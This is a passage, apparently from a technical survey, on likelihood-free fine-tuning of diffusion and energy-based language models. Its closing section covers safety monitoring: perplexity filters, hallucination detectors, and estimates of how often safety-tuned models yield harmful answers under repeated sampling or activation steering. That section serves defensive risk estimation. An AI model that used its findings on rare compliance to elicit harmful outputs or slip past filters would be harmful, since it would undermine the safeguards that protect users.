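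The loss also allows the model to get worse at denoising both images. Suppose βTω is 1,000 and all errors start at 0.100. If the preferred image's error falls to 0.099 and the rejected one's rises to 0.101, the preference score is 2. If the errors instead rise to 0.103 and 0.105, the score is still 2, even though the model now denoises the preferred image less accurately. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) points out that widening the margin does not necessarily preserve the model's performance on the preferred image. Like ELBOs, denoising errors have no fixed total, so they can all get worse together.

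### Policy gradients on score-entropy models

A policy gradient needs ∇log π(x), and in principle ratios can supply it. Let s(x)_y = π(y)/π(x). Because all probabilities sum to 1,

π(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ s(x)_y), summed over all other texts y

In the four-text example, the ratios from AA to AB, BA and BB are 2, 0.5 and 1.5, so AA has probability 1/5, or 0.2. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

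∇log π(x) = −Σ π(y) ∇log s(x)_y, summed over all other texts y

Making x more likely therefore means lowering the ratios of other texts' probabilities to that of x. But the sum includes every possible text, while the network outputs ratios only for texts that differ from x by one token. For AA, it outputs the ratios for AB and BA but not BB, and leaving BB out of the sum would give AA a probability of 0.29. For long texts, the network's 51 million ratios are only a tiny fraction of the terms in the sum.

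Zekri and Boullé (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, developed score entropy policy optimization (SEPO) for discrete diffusion models. It adapts policy gradient methods from continuous data and works with non-differentiable rewards, such as the output of an automatic checker. Li and colleagues describe it as a version of PPO and GRPO that uses importance sampling. *Discrete Adjoint Matching* (2026) lists SEPO with d1 and other policy gradient methods for discrete diffusion, many of which need approximations because the likelihood is intractable or the reward is not differentiable.

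The policy gradient is exact only if the ratios are consistent and the method accounts for all of them. An approximation that omits some ratios can point in the wrong direction on average, and more samples do not correct this. Errors in importance ratios are a second problem. A score-entropy model can avoid both problems by training on complete sampling runs, because its sampler turns the ratios into a known probability for each step. It can then use the exact gradient described in the previous section, which has the same drawbacks here.

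### Flow policy optimization: a loss in place of a log-likelihood

Flow matching trains a network to predict a direction of movement between noise and data. A training step mixes an output x with random noise ε to get x_t = (1 − t)x + tε, and the network v_θ learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the output to the noise. Its loss for that output is

ℓ_θ(x) = average over t and ε of ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − (ε − x)‖²

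Sampling follows the predicted direction backwards from noise. This is a deterministic flow like Song and colleagues', so an exact likelihood exists but takes too long to compute during reinforcement learning. Flow-GRPO gets round this by adding noise to the sampling steps. Flow policy optimization leaves the sampler alone and changes PPO's importance ratio to

ρ̂ = exp( ℓ_old(x) − ℓ_θ(x) )

If an update lowers the loss on an output from 0.50 to 0.40, the ratio is e^0.1, or about 1.11. PPO then clips the ratio and multiplies it by the advantage as usual. Computing the ratio takes a few passes with random t and ε, using the same draws for both networks. The number of passes does not depend on how many steps the sampler takes.

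The justification is that, with a particular weighting of the noise levels, the negative loss is an ELBO plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the ratio. The estimate then equals the true importance ratio multiplied by exp(−ΔG), where ΔG is how much the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO has grown since the old model. If the true ratio is 1.10 and the gap has grown by 0.2, the estimate is about 0.90, so PPO uses a ratio below 1 for an output that has become more likely. With other weightings, including the equal weights in the formula above, the negative loss need not be a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the clean output.

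PPO's correction for old samples therefore becomes less reliable with every update on the same batch. It is correct immediately after sampling, when the two networks are identical and the ratio is 1. Clipping still removes the incentive to push ρ̂ past the clipping limit, but ρ̂ may no longer reflect the probability of the output. This may have contributed to the method's poor score on Countdown when it was used as the baseline for DiPOD.

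### DiffusionNFT: good and bad samples without a likelihood

DiffusionNFT removes the importance ratio and turns reinforcement learning into a form of supervised training. The current model, v_old, generates images, and a reward model gives each a reward r between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that the image is good. Each image counts as a good example with weight r and as a bad one with weight 1 − r.

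Simply training on the good examples would waste the bad ones. DiffusionNFT uses both by defining two mixtures of the old and new networks:

v⁺ = (1 − b) v_old + b v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + b) v_old − b v_θ

The first moves from the old prediction towards the new one, and the second moves the same distance the opposite way. With v = ε − x as the correct direction, training minimises the average of

r ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − v‖²

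Training on a good image moves the new network v_θ towards that image's direction. When the image is bad, training instead moves the mirrored network v⁻ towards the image's direction, which moves v_θ away from it.

Setting the derivative to zero shows where this leads. Let a be the average reward of the images that could lie behind a noisy image x_t, and v_good the average direction for those images when each counts in proportion to its reward. If v_old is an accurate predictor for its own samples, the loss is lowest at

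v_θ = v_old + (2a/b) × (v_good − v_old)

So the network moves towards the good images at every noise level, without using any likelihood, ELBO or step probability. If every image has a reward of ½, the new network stays equal to the old one, even if v_old was inaccurate. Training needs only the finished images, so the model can generate them with any sampler, including a deterministic one.

The direction is sound because the reward-weighted images have a higher average reward than the originals. If half of the images have a reward of 0.8 and half 0.2, weighting each image by its reward raises the average from 0.5 to 0.68. The size of the step has less theoretical justification. With b = 1, the network covers 0.2 times the distance to v_good where the average reward is 0.1, and overshoots to 1.8 times the distance where it is 0.9. The tuned model therefore does not generally sample from the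 reward-weighted distribution, and no theorem guarantees that a step of this size raises the reward.

DiffusionNFT also lacks the link to π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, the best model for a reward with a KL penalty. Its parameter b controls how far the predictions move but does not limit the KL divergence between the tuned and reference models' outputs. A penalty on the squared difference between v_θ and the reference model's predictions can restore a limit for samplers that add noise at every step. For these samplers, the KL between the two models' runs is a weighted average of such squared differences over the tuned model's runs, and it is at least as large as the KL between their outputs. This bound relies on the added noise, so the same penalty does not provide one for a deterministic sampler.

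## Energy-based models and the unknown normalising constant

With an energy-based model, only one part of the log-likelihood is missing. If E(x, y) is the energy of answer y to prompt x, then

log π(y | x) = −E(x, y) − log Z(x)

One pass through the network gives the energy exactly, without a bound or sampling noise. Only the partition function Z(x) is unknown. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, but it differs between prompts and changes as the network is trained.

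### Where the partition function cancels

Take a prompt with four possible answers. Suppose that training leaves the first three energies alone and lowers the fourth from 10 to −3:

| Answer | Energy before | Probability before | Energy after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 66.5% | 0 | 4.6% |
| Second | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 1.7% |
| Third | 2 | 9.0% | 2 | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 10 | 0.003% | −3 | 93.0% |

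DPO subtracts one answer's log-likelihood from another's under each model, and log Z(x) cancels in both subtractions. DPO can therefore compute its loss exactly from the energies alone. The difference in log-likelihood between the first two answers is 1 both before and after training.

But because of the same cancellation, the DPO loss does not reflect the collapse in the table. If raters compared only the first three answers, the loss is the same before and after, although the first answer has become 14 times less likely. Nothing in the loss prevents this, and because one network computes the energy of every answer, an update meant for the rated answers can easily change the energy of an unrated one. An autoregressive model can also lose probability to unrated answers, but its developers would notice that the log-likelihood of the first answer had fallen from −0.41 to −3.07. With an energy-based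 model, they would have to draw samples or estimate Z to find out.

In a policy gradient, Z cancels under one condition. For a group of answers yᵢ to the same prompt with advantages Aᵢ,

Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x) = −Σ Aᵢ ∇E(x, yᵢ) − (Σ Aᵢ) ∇log Z(x)

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the advantages sum to zero and the ∇log Z term disappears. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0 have advantages of ½ and −½ before any rescaling, and the update lowers the energy of the first and raises that of the second. Adding a constant to every advantage, as DiPOD does, would bring ∇log Z back. Importance ratios that differ between answers would also bring it back, so the cancellation is exact for only one update per batch. If the fourth answer in the table were bad, a policy gradient would correct the collapse, unlike DPO, because 93% of the model's samples would be that answer and each would earn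 a low reward.

Other methods compare the same answer under two models, and each model has its own Z. With the "before" column as the old or reference model, leaving out both partition functions gives the following errors:

| Quantity | From energies alone | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the first to the second answer, after training (DPO) | 1 | 1 |
| Log-ratio of the first answer between the models (KTO) | 0 | −2.66 |
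| Importance ratio of the first answer (PPO, GRPO) | 1 | 0.07 |
| KL divergence from the old model | 12.1 | 9.4 |

KTO's batch average does not correct its log-ratio, because log Z shifts by a different amount for each prompt. Training could in principle estimate the missing factor Z_new/Z_old, which equals the average of exp(E_old − E_new) over the old model's answers. In this example the factor is 14.4, but the old model writes the fourth answer only about once in 33,000 samples, and the estimate is exactly 1 when the samples don't include that answer.

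### Why sampling becomes the hard part

Policy gradients, KL penalties and best-of-N all need samples, but an energy-based model only scores finished texts. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) explains that sampling from such a model usually takes Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some text and changes it repeatedly. In Gibbs sampling, for instance, each step picks a position and redraws its token given all the others. This requires a sum over the vocabulary at one position, not over all texts, so it avoids computing Z.

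Sampling accurately can take a very large number of steps. Suppose that "New York" and "Los Angeles" both have energy 0, while "New Angeles" and "Los York" have energy 10. A chain that changes one token at a time can reach the other city only through one of the mixed names, and it leaves "New York" about once in 22,000 steps. If the sampler stops after a thousand steps, it will probably have produced only the city it started from, even though the model makes both cities equally likely.

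Blondel and colleagues note that such chains are hard to parallelise and that nobody runs them to convergence, so the samples are not truly independent. This undermines even best-of-N, because its KL guarantee requires independent samples from the reference model. Finding one low-energy output requires neither Z nor a representative sample, and some world models plan this way.

### Ordinary tuning already aims at an energy-based model

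The best model for a reward with a KL penalty, π* = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, is energy-based, with the energy −log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) uses this to show that KL-penalised reinforcement learning is a form of distribution matching, with π* as the distribution to match. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) also starts from this energy-based form. The same form also arises for objectives other than reward maximisation. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) trains a model to reproduce the average features of good answers, and with a KL penalty the solution is again the base model multiplied by an exponential.

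In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They argue that this separates deciding which distribution the developer wants from deciding how to approximate it. A tuned model can then fail because the reward describes the wrong target or because training did not reach the target, and the two failures need different remedies.

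Blondel and colleagues ask why one would train at all if π* is known up to a constant, and answer that sampling from π* is intractable. Strictly, exact sampling is possible but often slow. If the reward has a known maximum r_max, one can draw an answer from the reference model, keep it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), and otherwise try again. The kept answers follow π* exactly, and the procedure needs no likelihood. In the earlier two-answer example, where the reference model writes the good answer 20% of the time and β is 0.5, this takes about 3.2 draws per kept answer. If the model wrote the good answer once in 10,000 draws and β were small enough to reject nearly everything else, it would take thousands.

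Training does this computation once instead of at every use. Several recent methods therefore train a diffusion language model towards π* while trying to avoid computing either the likelihood or Z.

### GDSD: a teacher made from the model's own predictions

*GDSD* works with the denoiser's predictions for partly masked answers. Let z be a masked version of answer y, and p(y | z) the probability that the denoiser fills the blanks with the tokens of y. In each round the current model, π_old, writes answers and the program computes their advantages. The target for the updated denoiser is

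log p*(y | z) = (1 − β) log p_old(y | z) + β log p_ref(y | z) + ψA(y) − log Z(z)

where ψ sets how much the advantage counts. The "teacher" p* is not a separate network. It is a mixture of the old and reference predictions, shifted towards answers with high advantages. If every round reached its target, repeated rounds would settle at p_ref exp(ψA/β), up to normalisation, which has the same form as π*.

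GDSD trains the denoiser to minimise the squared difference between log p_θ(y | z) and log p*(y | z). The target is hard to compute because its normalising constant, Z(z), is a sum over every way to fill the blanks. The simpler version of the method leaves Z(z) out. This is reasonable because adding the same constant to all of a network's raw outputs, called logits, doesn't change the probabilities. But the logits can drift over many rounds.

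The other version centres the logits by subtracting their average over the vocabulary at each position. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1, and so do logits of 7, 6 and 5. Any constant disappears, including log Z(z). With p̄ for the centred quantities, the loss is

[log p̄_θ(y | z) − log p̄_old(y | z) − ψA(y)]² + β [log p̄_θ(y | z) − log p̄_ref(y | z)]²

The loss contains no ELBO and no importance ratio, so the gap between the bound and the likelihood cannot distort a ratio. The answer also doesn't have to come from the distribution that the loss describes, so the mismatch between that distribution and the confidence-based sampler is less harmful.

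The denoiser can't exactly match the teacher while several positions are masked, because it predicts each masked position independently and the reward can make the teacher's tokens depend on each other.

The scores below are averages over answers of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The comparison column gives the score of the best ELBO-based method tested, which is SPG for GSM8K and HumanEval-Plus on LLaDA, and ESPO everywhere else.

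| Model and task | Before tuning | Best ELBO-based method | GDSD, Z left out | GDSD, centred logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, Sudoku | 8.5 | 71.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 |
| Dream-7B, Countdown | 11.2 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| LLaDA-8B, Sudoku | 15.7 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, Countdown | 18.7 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, MATH500 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
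| LLaDA-8B, HumanEval-Plus | 31.7 | 35.0 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| LLaDA-8B, MBPP | 38.8 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 |

The largest gain, 19.6 points, is for Dream-7B on Sudoku. On LLaDA, most gains are between one and five points. Centring adds 10 and 16 points on Dream but lowers three of the six LLaDA scores, even though it makes the training reward more stable. *GDSD* suggests that the centred version may overfit to the training reward. It also concludes from the LLaDA results that the normalising constant hardly matters in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the Dream results.

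### Diffusion-Gibbs Alignment: a learned energy as a weight

Minimising the forward divergence KL(p* ‖ p_θ), instead of the squared difference, also brings a model close to the teacher. *GDSD* shows that this gives ordinary denoising training with each answer weighted by exp(ψA). *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs via Energy-Based Gibbs Alignment* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this kind but takes the weights from a learned energy.

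Their method, Diffusion-Gibbs Alignment (DGA), alternates two steps. The model first writes several answers to a prompt, and a checker gives each a reward. A second network, with the same architecture as the model but its own output layer, learns energies by ranking pairs of these answers, so that the one with the higher reward gets the lower energy. As in DPO, only differences between energies enter the loss, and the constant cancels. The model then trains on its own answers with the usual denoising loss, each weighted by

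wᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/α) / Σ exp(−Eⱼ/α), summed over the answers j in the group

Dividing by the group's total removes the constant here as well. On GSM8K, energy averaged −2.7 for correct solutions and 1.6 for incorrect ones. With α = 1, a group with one correct and two incorrect answers at these energies would have weights of 97.4%, 1.3% and 1.3%. DGA limits the size of each weight, and a penalty keeps the denoiser's predictions for masked tokens near those of a reference model.

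Since all weights are positive, DGA only raises ELBOs. This avoids the unsound step of lowering a lower bound for bad answers, but the model also learns very little from them. *GDSD* attributes this weakness to this whole family of losses.

Fan and colleagues tuned LLaDA-8B and tested it with 256-token answers. The main competing method, d-TreeRPO, estimates advantages by branching each generation into a tree.

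| Method | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 6.7 | 19.5 | 76.7 | 32.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| diffu-GRPO | 12.9 | 31.3 | 79.8 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| d-TreeRPO | 92.9 | 71.1 | 81.2 | 37.7 | not given | not given |
| DGA | 94.1 | 73.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 47.8 |

The DGA paper calls these results a new state of the art, but its comparison leaves out SPG, which had already scored higher on GSM8K and about the same on MATH500. DGA's advantage over d-TreeRPO in training time is clearer. On eight A100 GPUs, DGA trained in 17.5 hours, compared with 52.8 for d-TreeRPO and 14.2 for diffu-GRPO.

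In the ablation, replacing the learned energies with the raw rewards lowered GSM8K accuracy from 84.8% to 79.2% (with 512-token answers), although the checker had already graded every answer and the energies only approximate its grades. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to the rewards being all or nothing, whereas the energies vary smoothly. With raw rewards, a few answers dominated each update, and the effective number of samples fell from 94 to 19. The energy network therefore seems to help by evening out the weights. A less steep function of the reward might do the same without a second network, but they did not test one.

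### EMBR: matching energies directly

Shankar (2026), in *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, starts from the fact that log π_θ − log π_ref − r/β is the same for every answer to a prompt if the model equals π*. The method, EMBR, penalises any variation in this quantity:

loss = average of [log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β + c(x)]²

The unknown log Z(x) becomes part of c(x), which a small extra network can learn. Alternatively, c(x) cancels if we subtract the same expression for a second answer to the prompt. This version resembles DPO, but it fits the difference between two rewards rather than the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other.

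The answers can come from any source, and no importance ratios are needed. When they come from the current model, the gradient is proportional to the ordinary policy gradient for the KL-penalised reward. With a fixed dataset, EMBR matches the target only on the answers that the data cover. In the four-answer example, if the data covered only the first three answers, the loss could be zero whatever the energy of the fourth.

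For a true energy-based model, the pairwise form of this loss would be exact. A diffusion language model doesn't provide energies, so EMBR uses ELBOs instead, which reintroduces the bias. To address this, a third version, EMBR-U, combines the ELBO with the upper bound from SPG to bound the true error, then minimises the largest possible squared error.

That argument omits the huge constant that SPG's upper bound needs, so the range may not contain the true error. EMBR-U may still help because its loss grows with the distance between the two quantities, so training pushes them closer together.

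With new answers generated throughout training, EMBR-U did about as well as earlier methods. At 256 tokens, it reached 83.1% on GSM8K, 37.1% on MATH500 and 40.1% on HumanEval, compared with 81.1%, 38.6% and 36.0% for d1. Shankar took the figures for other methods from the literature. The results from training on a fixed dataset are weak evidence for the method. EMBR-U scored 68.5% on GSM8K and the ELBO version of DPO 58.2%, but the untuned model scores between 68.7% and 78.2%, depending on the answer length, so neither method improved it. The same comparison lists VRPO at 63.9%, whereas Zhu and colleagues had reported 83.3%.

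### PADRE: one token at a time, given all the others

A way to avoid Z for whole texts is to look only at single tokens. Shankar (2026), in *PADRE*, replaces the likelihood with the pseudo-likelihood, an idea that the statistician Julian Besag proposed in 1975:

PL(y) = π(y₁ | all other tokens) × π(y₂ | all other tokens) × … × π(yₙ | all other tokens)

Each factor of the pseudo-likelihood compares texts that differ in one position, so its normalising constant is a sum over the vocabulary. A masked diffusion model estimates each factor in one pass, with only the token at that position masked. The pseudo-likelihood is not a probability, because its values can sum to more than 1 across texts. If a model writes "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, either word determines the other, so both texts have a pseudo-likelihood of 1 and the sum is 2.

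The method relies on a theorem that two distributions are the same if they give every text a positive probability and agree on all of these single-token predictions. PADRE therefore trains the model's predictions to match those of π*. The target's constant for each position depends on the surrounding tokens, and it drops out of the update only because training treats those tokens as fixed.

The theorem offers less reassurance when tokens depend strongly on each other. Suppose a reward favours "New York", so the target distribution gives it a probability of 88%. "York" still almost certainly follows "New", and "Angeles" still follows "Los". The target therefore differs from the original distribution only in its predictions for mixed texts such as "New Angeles", which the model almost never generates. As a result, the exact version of PADRE gets hardly any signal about which city to choose.

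The exact version is also slow because it needs a pass for every token. One shortcut masks several tokens at once. Masking all of them gives d1's one-pass estimate, and masking one at a time gives the exact version. Another shortcut predicts each token from those the sampler had already placed. Both shortcuts include predictions made before the city is settled, which may partly make up for their errors.

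Shankar tested how close these estimates are to LLaDA-8B's true probabilities. The KL divergence was 2.87 on GSM8K and 3.15 on MATH500 for d1's estimate, and around 1 or less for PADRE's single-token predictions. The d1 figures are for whole answers and the PADRE figure is an average over single tokens, so they are not directly comparable.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B before tuning | 78.3 | 36.2 |
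| d1 | 82.1 | 40.2 |
| PADRE, several tokens masked | 83.6 | 41.9 |
| PADRE, sampler's order | 84.8 | 41.2 |
| PADRE, full version | 85.6 | 40.9 |
| PADRE, full version with random prompt masking | 87.3 | 42.4 |

On MATH500, both shortcuts did slightly better than the full version without prompt masking. PADRE also improved code generation, raising the MBPP score at 256 tokens from 39.7% to 47.4%, compared with 44.7% for d1. On GSM8K, d1 was ahead with a small compute budget, but PADRE overtook it once training had covered enough token positions. The practical loss adds GRPO's clipped ratios, which the theorem does not cover. Shankar did not test Sudoku and expects the approximations might do worse there, because such puzzles take long chains of reasoning.

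### Language models built on energies

An energy is appealing because it scores a text as a whole. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* lists the drawbacks of normalising one token at a time, as autoregressive models do. The designer must fix the order of the tokens, the model trains on human text but continues its own text when generating, and it chooses each token without looking ahead. A residual energy-based model uses an ordinary language model to propose text and multiplies that model's probabilities by exp(−E), where E is the energy, so the energy only has to correct the proposals.

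Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models apply this correction at every denoising step. The denoiser proposes several ways to fill the blanks, and the sampler picks one, favouring lower energies. If the proposals are "New York" with energy 0 and "New Angeles" with energy 5, it picks "New York" 99.3% of the time. This addresses the error from filling positions independently, but it gives each denoising step its own partition function, which makes trajectory likelihoods intractable as well.

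Other designs use energies inside a model that still predicts the next token. Energy-Based Transformers start from a rough prediction and improve it by gradient descent on a learned energy. For text, this produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary, so one can still compute the likelihood as a product. *NRGPT* (2026) makes a small change to the GPT architecture so that each layer moves the tokens across an energy landscape. It works on Shakespeare's text and on ListOps, a test with nested list operations, although the versions that perform true gradient descent are not always the best. Earlier, *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) introduced E-ARM, which stores an energy in the constant that can be added to all logits without changing the probabilities. GDSD removes this same constant by centring.

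In principle, every autoregressive model is also an energy-based one. Blondel and colleagues prove an exact correspondence between the two for texts of limited length. In the toy language from the first section, AB has energy 0, AA and BB have energy 1, and BA has energy 2. To choose the first token correctly, an autoregressive model needs the total weight of the texts that begin with each token, which is 1 + 0.368 = 1.368 for A and 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503 for B. It therefore writes A first with probability 1.368/(1.368 + 0.503) = 0.731, and B after A with probability 1/1.368, which is also 0.731. The product is 0.53, the same probability that AB has under the energy-based model.

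In their general formula, the logit for a token is its immediate score plus the logarithm of the total weight of all possible continuations:

q(context, token) = r(context, token) + V(context followed by token)

V is the logarithm of a partition function, which sums over all possible continuations of the text. An autoregressive model that matches an energy-based one has learned these sums implicitly, which is why its likelihood is easy to compute. Computing r from q takes time proportional to the length of the text, but computing q from r exactly takes time exponential in that length, so in practice q has to be approximated through training. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is one way to train this approximation, and π* is the energy-based model being approximated.

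Blondel and colleagues also bound how far the two models can diverge when learning is imperfect. If no logit is off by more than ε, the KL divergence between them is at most 2Tε for texts of up to T tokens. With 200 tokens and errors of at most 0.01, the bound is 4 nats. It does not establish that training can achieve such accuracy, which requires the network to predict the value of every continuation from the earlier tokens alone. Their experiments confirm the correspondence on synthetic languages small enough to compute Z exactly.

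## Monitoring, testing and watermarking without token probabilities

Developers and auditors also use token probabilities after training to screen text, to judge how sure a model is of an answer, and to estimate how often it will do harm. A rough score is enough for some of these uses, but others require the probability that the deployed sampler produces a particular text. In those cases, an error of a few nats can make a serious risk look negligible.

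### Filters for unusual text

A perplexity filter scores a prompt or a finished answer with a language model and blocks it if the perplexity is above a threshold. This catches garbled strings that no ordinary user would type. The scoring model can be separate from the one that answers, so a developer who switches to a diffusion model can keep a small autoregressive model as the filter.

Using the diffusion model itself as the scorer is harder. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) needs at least 256 passes for an accurate ELBO, even with masking rates spaced evenly to reduce noise. The bound is also looser for some kinds of text than for others. Turok and colleagues found that LLaDA-8B's ELBO gave a perplexity about 5% above the exact value for a confidence-based sampler on Wikipedia text, and about 8% above it on news articles. A threshold that suits one kind of text may therefore be slightly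 wrong for another.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, propose a score called DiSE that takes a single pass. The denoiser sees the whole text with nothing masked, and the score is the average log-probability it gives to the tokens that are already there:

DiSE(x) = (1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x), summed over all n positions i

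The denoiser is not trained to predict visible tokens, so its predictions for them may not be meaningful. Zhong and colleagues tested this by replacing one token in a text with a random one and checking the prediction at that position. In 20,000 trials, the original token was among the top five predictions 89% of the time, so the network relies heavily on the surrounding text. All 15 natural sentences they tried also scored higher than versions made of random tokens. Filtering in practice is harder, because a filter must let through legitimate but unusual text such as computer code.

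### Scoring multiple-choice answers

Many benchmarks compute the likelihood of each candidate answer and take the highest as the model's choice, which needs one pass per candidate with an autoregressive model. For diffusion models, *The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II* (2026) estimates the ELBO of the question and the candidate together from 1,024 samples. The likelihood of the question is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood can differ between candidates. If the gap is 1 nat larger for the correct answer than for a wrong one, the benchmark selects the wrong answer whenever its log-likelihood is less than 1 nat below the correct answer's.

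Zhong and colleagues compared DiSE with ELBO estimates on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on GPQA:

| Model and score | Passes | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct, ELBO from one mask | 1 | 30.6% | 21.2% |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct, ELBO from 32 masks | 32 | 47.8% | 28.6% |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct, DiSE | 1 | 54.2% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, exact likelihood | 1 | 53.0% | 30.4% |

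An ELBO estimated from one mask does little better than guessing. DiSE beats the estimate from 32 masks with a fraction of the compute, but an accurate estimate takes at least 256 masks. The comparison therefore does not show that DiSE would beat an accurate ELBO estimate.

Test designers can avoid the problem by making the answer a single letter. With one masked position, only one denoising run is possible, and the denoiser gives the exact probability of each letter in one pass.

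### Uncertain and made-up answers

A language model sometimes states falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. Low token probabilities can be a warning sign, but they also occur when the model knows the fact and could phrase it in many ways. Semantic entropy separates the two. The program samples several answers to the same question, a second model groups those with the same meaning, and the program computes

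H = −Σ P(c) log P(c), summed over the groups c

One version estimates P(c), the probability of group c, from the likelihoods of the answers in that group. Another uses only the share of samples that fall into the group. Under the second version, if seven of ten answers mean "Paris", two mean "Lyon" and one means "Rome", the entropy is 0.80 nats. It is zero if all ten mean "Paris".

The version that counts samples works unchanged for a diffusion model. The likelihood version could mislead if it used ELBOs. If the ELBO fell 3 nats further below the true log-likelihood for the "Lyon" answers than for the others, their weight would shrink about twentyfold and the model would look surer than it is. Counting can miss rare answers, since an answer that the model gives 1% of the time appears in fewer than one in ten batches of ten samples. It also can't reveal a mistake that the model always repeats,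 because the entropy is then zero. The samples must come from the deployed sampler, since a lower temperature reduces the variety of answers.

DiSE is a faster but less direct signal. Zhong and colleagues generated five answers to each question in a set of mathematics and arithmetic problems, and measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one. DiSE improved on the one-mask ELBO by 10.5% on average, with about the same compute. But DiSE mostly measures whether the tokens fit together. Like the pseudo-likelihood, it could give both "New York" and "Los Angeles" a high score when the model's probability is split between them.

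Unlike autoregressive models, diffusion models also leave a record of how uncertain the denoiser was about every position after every step. *DeMTS* (2026) treats this record as a set of time series and trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the answer contains false or unsupported content. An earlier detector, TraceDet, selects a few key steps. *DynHD* (2026) argues that this misses how entropy changes over the whole denoising process, a pattern whose range and shape vary a great deal between questions.

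*TRE* (2026) reports that such trained detectors perform well compared with methods designed for autoregressive models but may not generalise beyond their training data, so it proposes a detector that needs no training. All these detectors rely on a statistical link between uncertainty and error, but a rapid fall in entropy means only that the model has settled on an answer, which may still be wrong.

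### Estimating rare harmful outputs

A model that answers billions of requests will eventually produce outputs that did not appear in ordinary tests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several safety-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always took the most probable token, but 74.0% produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each.

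In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more queries. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The researchers assume that, among the most dangerous queries, −log(−log p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the highest p is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast for 10,000 queries shrinks it by another third, to about −2.7, which gives a p of 0.2%. In practice, they fit the line to the ten highest values in the test.

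In experiments by Jones and colleagues on dangerous chemicals and biological substances, forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates the dangerous error because they give developers a false sense of security.

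Most of these experiments measure p as the likelihood of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because an autoregressive model can score either in one pass. Replacing the likelihood with an ELBO would understate the risk. At the gap of 0.15 per token that Ivanov and colleagues measured, the ELBO would understate the probability of a 20-token sentence by a factor of about 20. If the true probability is one in a million per query, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing the sentence at least once, but the estimate based on the ELBO would be 5%. For a 200-token answer, the same gap would understate the probability by a factor of about ten trillion.

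Multiplying the result by a safety margin doesn't reliably fix this, because the gap varies between texts. If the sampler doesn't fill positions at random, the ELBO might even be too high, as it was for the toy text AB when the sampler started on the right.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, measure errors with a loss that reflects the danger of underestimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

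p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate that is 20 times too high receives a loss of 2.0, while one that is 20 times too low receives a loss of 16.0. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that this loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, and that overestimates can also do harm by causing false alarms and directing auditors to the wrong places.

### Risk estimates that remain valid

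Counting harmful samples gives an unbiased estimate of a query's elicitation probability for any sampler. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts based on such counts, using 10,000 queries and 100 to 500 answers per query. The forecasts remained accurate, but the test took at least a million answers. Counting also gives an upper limit on the probability, which an ELBO can't. If 10,000 independent answers to a query include no harmful one, its elicitation probability is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

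Turok and colleagues' replay method gives the exact probability of one specified sentence for samplers with a fixed filling rule. It covers only that wording, and Jones and colleagues note that the same instructions can be worded in many different ways.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They add a vector to the target model's internal activations to make a steered version that complies more often, draw answers from that version, and correct for the difference:

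risk = average of [p(y | x)/q(y | x)] × h(y), over answers y drawn from q

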